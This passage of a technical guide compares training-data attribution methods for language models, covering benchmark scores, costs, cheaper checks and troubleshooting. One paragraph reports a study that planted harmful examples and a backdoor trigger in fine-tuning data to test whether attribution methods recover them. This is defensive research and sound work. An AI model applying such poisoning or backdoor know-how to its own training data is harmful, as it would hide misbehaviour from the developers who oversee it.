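A test against one fixed run has no such noise, so a perfect score of 1 is possible. But it measures how well a method predicts the effects in that run, which may differ from the average effects across runs. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, MAGIC's scores were accurate within their own windows but almost unrelated between seeds, so even a perfect prediction of the average effects would score badly against any one of those runs.

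MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with SOURCE's 0.46 on FashionMNIST. MAGIC's score comes from a fixed run with 1% of the data removed, while SOURCE's comes from averages over several runs with half the data removed. The datasets and models also differ.

### Four methods on the same test

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The last column of the table converts each LDS into the chance that, of two random subsets, the one with the larger predicted effect also has the larger true effect.

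| Method | LDS | Ordinary correlation | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | 94% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | 59% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | 56% |

The comparison copied Ilyas and Engstrom's setup, which suits MAGIC because the training run responds smoothly to the data weights. TrackStar compressed its gradients, while EK-FAC used full gradients.

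For the timing comparison, Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and gradient cosine similarity on one GPU. They scored a single query with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and increased the amount of training text a thousandfold. They compared each method's running time with the time needed to train on the same text. According to the documentation for Bergson, their library, MAGIC takes the equivalent of 3 to 5 training runs, and EK-FAC or TrackStar takes about 1 to 2.

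The less accurate methods save only a few training runs compared with MAGIC when there is one query. For 50 queries, MAGIC would need 150 to 250 training runs, while the other methods can share most of their work among the queries. Retraining the 400 models for the accuracy test still took more computation than calculating MAGIC's scores.

Implementation can change how the methods rank by speed. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query. TRAK needed several models, and fitting the curvature matrix seemed to take most of EK-FAC's time.

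### A newer comparison

In October 2026, Quirke and colleagues published a larger leaderboard, again for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. It adds a second test that removes the highest-scoring 1% of the data and retrains the model. The last column shows how much more the query loss rose than it did after removing data at random.

| Method | LDS | Extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.931 | 0.100 |
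| EK-FAC refined with ASTRA | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| SOURCE | 0.473 | 0.071 |
| EK-FAC | 0.454 | 0.070 |
| TrackStar, without optimizer scaling | 0.276 | 0.045 |
| BM25 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.156 | 0.021 |
| TRAK, eight models | 0.138 | 0.032 |
| Semantic search | 0.132 | 0.049 |

Refining EK-FAC with a better solver helped far more than using SOURCE's extra checkpoints, at least on this task. EK-FAC's LDS was also much higher than the 0.257 in the first test. The new run made four passes over the text, and other settings may have differed too, so even results from the same library and model need their setups checked before they are compared.

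### What a correlation of 0.26 permits

The chances in the earlier table assume that predicted and true effects follow a joint normal distribution. For a rank correlation ρ, the chance of ordering two subsets correctly is then

P = ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

For ρ = 0.26, r is 0.27 and P is 0.59, so EK-FAC's scores in the first test would put about 41 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Guessing would get about 50 wrong.

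The predicted order of two subsets is more reliable when their predicted effects are far apart. If one subset's predicted effect is two standard deviations above the average and the other's is two below, the chance that the order is right rises to about 78%. Such pairs are rare among random subsets.

A user could still improve a dataset with these scores, because many slightly favourable choices can add up. But the scores are not strong enough evidence to claim that one group mattered more than another.

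The LDS doesn't separately measure accuracy at the top of the ranking, which is often what users care about. On the October leaderboard, EK-FAC's LDS was about half of MAGIC's, but removing its top-ranked items had 70% of the effect of removing MAGIC's. The LDS also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC because they weren't of the right order of magnitude. A plot of true against predicted changes in loss would show errors of scale, since accurate predictions lie along a line with a slope of 1.

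### Cheaper checks and how they mislead

Removing the top-scored items and comparing the result with a random removal takes only a few retrainings and gives causal evidence about the removed set. But it doesn't test the order of items within that set, or the rest of the ranking. Semantic search, which finds texts with a similar meaning, had about half of MAGIC's effect on the leaderboard, even though its LDS was only 0.13. It may succeed by removing much of a topic at once, even if it ranks items within the topic poorly.

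The developer can also fine-tune a model on planted items, such as invented facts or harmful examples, and check whether the method finds them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmful examples made up at most 3.5% of the top ten results from influence functions, but at least 90% of those from LESS. The share was at least 99% for the researchers' own method, RepT, which compares the models' internal representations and their gradients.

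The second test used a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model misbehave. RepT again found nearly all the planted examples, while the share LESS found fell to between 6% and 24%. These results show that RepT is useful for finding contaminated data, but not that it predicts the effect of removing training examples, because two texts can have similar representations without either having much effect on the model's answer to the other. A method can also fail this test even if its leave-one-out scores are right, when the planted examples are very similar to each other.

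The search for wrong labels has a related weakness, because a method can find them by their large gradients alone.

For large models, researchers often take one extra training step on each top-ranked item and see whether the query loss falls. This check can mislead, as the two-step run shows. Training ended at θ = 1.75 with a query loss of 0.031. An extra step on a moves θ to 1.375 and raises the loss to 0.195, so a appears harmful. The final-checkpoint influence function also marks a as harmful, with a score of −0.094. But a helped, because training without it ends with a higher loss of 0.125. The check and the score match because both measure a's effect on the finished model.

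### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence functions itself, since a change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

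Later results support the first reason but suggest that the problem is partly fixable. On the October leaderboard, refining EK-FAC with ASTRA raised the LDS from 0.454 to 0.685. The second reason fits the non-convergence gap found by Bae and colleagues. The third is harder to accept as a general obstacle, because MAGIC also uses a derivative and predicts changes in loss almost perfectly in some language model fine-tuning runs. Loss can still be a poor measure of behaviour, for instance when a small change in probabilities changes which answer the model gives. Some earlier tests also probably used too few runs to detect the effects of single items, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue.

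*Under the Influence* ran a more controlled test. It trained GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. For queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, it counted how many of each method's top ten results came from the removed sentences. For the largest training set, the best method's share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35%.

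Many of the other results were still relevant. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself" without containing the pattern. The setting was also favourable, because the experimenters could subtract a sentence's influence on a wrong version of the query. Without this subtraction, influence scores were much less useful for two of the four grammatical patterns.

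The facts were harder to isolate. For facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model's accuracy was 20.5%. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. A test that counts only such sentences as correct can therefore give a method a lower score for finding other causes.

### When plain text search does as well

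BM25, the word-matching formula, found the reflexive pronouns perfectly in the same experiments and matched the best influence method on one other pattern. It did worse on facts, partly because of the subtraction. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves little more than a search for "France".

BM25 also beat TrackStar in the leaderboard's removal test, though not on LDS. The intervals overlapped when the test removed whole blocks of text, but BM25 was clearly ahead when the test removed single tokens, with a rise in loss of 0.677 against 0.492 for TrackStar.

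Results from other benchmarks conflict. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested attribution methods on selecting data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and the results depended on how each task was designed. Yu and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks differ in their training data, queries and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell why BM25 wins on some and loses on others.

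Their own experiments with invented facts suggest one reason gradient methods fail. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p. Its gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient is therefore 100 times smaller under cross-entropy than under the negative log-odds. The token that states the fact may then contribute less to the document's score than dozens of irrelevant tokens.

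Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds gradients and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, gradient dot products found 100% of the correct documents in one test with 50 documents per fact, up from 1%. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

They then tested the change by retraining on a separate set of encyclopedia facts. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy fell by 40% with log-odds gradients and by 8% with the original scores. With both changes, the fall increased from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for gradient dot products.

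This is good evidence that the new scores are better at finding important documents. It is also a little surprising, because the model was trained on cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy gradient is the correct one for a very small change in an item's weight. The reason may be that a closely fitted document has almost no gradient, even though removing it entirely would matter, as in the earlier weight-decay example. But log-odds scores don't estimate the change in loss, so a user can't read them as the sizes of removal effects.

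### Do group effects add up?

The LDS tests sums of scores, so it partly tests whether the effects of individual training items add up. For most methods, one can't tell whether a low LDS comes from inaccurate individual scores or from interactions between items. The cause is easier to identify for MAGIC because its derivatives are exact. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the fall in MAGIC's LDS when larger shares of the data are removed to curvature: the effect of removing data no longer grows linearly.

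Curvature varies. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, removing more data made MAGIC less accurate for an image classifier but not for a language model fine-tuned on stories. Datamodels, which are also additive, stayed accurate with half of CIFAR-10 removed. So an additive function can be accurate far from the full dataset, even where the sum of leave-one-out effects is inaccurate.

All of these tests remove random items, so they rarely remove a whole group of documents that state the same fact. Suppose ten documents state a fact and the model needs only one of them. A random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in 1,024 draws, and if only 1% is removed, the chance is about 10⁻²⁰. A method could therefore have an excellent LDS and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing all ten.

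Three retrainings can directly test whether effects add up within a group split into halves A and B: one without A, one without B and one without both. If effects add up, removing both halves changes the query by the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The two-step run fails this test, because removing both items has a much larger effect than that sum. Near-duplicates should go into different halves, since otherwise the test can't detect that they replace each other. If the effect being tested is an average over runs, each retraining needs to be repeated with enough seeds to make the differences clear.

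### Choosing a method

Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full unrolling that time and computation allow. The number of queries, access to training and the size of the corpus narrow the choice further.

| Situation | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few groups, chosen in advance | Retraining without each group | One run per group, for any number of queries |
| A few queries, control of training, high accuracy needed | MAGIC | 3–5 runs per query |
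| Several saved checkpoints, or training in stages | SOURCE | A few times the cost of EK-FAC |
| Only the finished model, a moderate corpus | EK-FAC, refined with ASTRA if possible | About 1–2 runs, plus the refinement |
| Many queries, or a very large corpus | Compressed gradients, as in LoGra, LoRIF or TrackStar | One pass over the corpus, plus storage |
| A search for passages that state a fact | BM25 | Very little, but no estimate of removal effects |

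The first row is easy to overlook. Someone who wants to compare three publishers can retrain three times, which takes about as much compute as a single MAGIC query and directly measures the effect on every query. If they want to know about the next model instead of this one, each comparison needs several seeds.

MAGIC is the best choice for fine-tuning data when the exact order of the items matters, or when a developer has to filter out hazardous knowledge very accurately. Before using it, the developer should check that the run responds smoothly to changes in the data weights. Quirke and colleagues provide a command for this check and warn that smoothness is low in some settings, including early pretraining.

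Hardware may rule out some options. On a machine with eight GPUs, Quirke and colleagues completed EK-FAC for models of up to 14 billion parameters, while plain gradient dot products worked for one with 72 billion. A developer who still has to fine-tune can save memory by training only a LoRA adapter and tracing that.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. According to Bergson's *Limitations*, the library doesn't score the expert parameters in a common recent layout, so a search could finish normally and still leave out a large part of the model.

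The user should choose the method and settings before looking at the top documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* warns that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports a desired claim. Reporting every method tried would make this harder.

### Symptoms and likely causes

- **The same items top every query.** They probably have large gradients, in which case cosine similarity reduces the problem. If the queries share a template, its wording may be responsible instead.
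- **Very short fragments fill the top results.** Cosine similarity can overcorrect, because a single matching name makes up most of a short text's gradient. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top results for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."
- **The ranking changes with damping.** The scores depend on directions in which the loss is nearly flat and the estimated curvature is unreliable. Bergson's developers have seen this in some toy models but not clearly in models the size of GPT-2 or larger.
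- **The ranking changes with the seed.** The effects may really differ between runs, or the scores may be noise. Retraining against one fixed run distinguishes the two: if the scores predict that run well, the differences are real. A developer planning a new model should average over seeds either way.
- **The ranking changes when the query is reworded.** Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, selected the top 5% of training examples for five wordings of the same queries. With LESS on Llama-2-7B, any two selections shared about 65% of their examples on average. For mathematics problems on another model, they shared only about 23%. Averaging over several wordings should help, and so did using a layer whose gradients stayed stable across wordings.
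- **An item's gradient changes with its batch.** Bergson's *Numerical Stability* traces this to fast attention routines that don't always give the same result. Higher precision can fix it but made one model's gradient collection take nearly three times as long. A faster 32-bit setting, which may be enough, added only 13%. The same diagnostic also detects chat templates that insert the marker for the start or end of a text twice.
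- **Scores are infinite or undefined.** In MAGIC, the usual suspects are Adam's square root, which a constant inside the root can fix, and a sensitivity that grows over thousands of steps, which a shorter window avoids.
- **Documents that plainly state a fact score near zero.** The model may already predict their tokens with confidence, in which case log-odds gradients can help. The fact may also appear in many other documents.
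- **The LDS is clearly negative.** The scores probably use the opposite sign convention from the test.
- **Every method has an LDS near zero.** The test itself may be too noisy. Retrain each subset a second time with a new seed and correlate the two sets of results. If that correlation is 0.25, even a perfect prediction of the average could reach only about √0.25 = 0.5 against single runs. Removing more data or averaging more seeds raises this limit.
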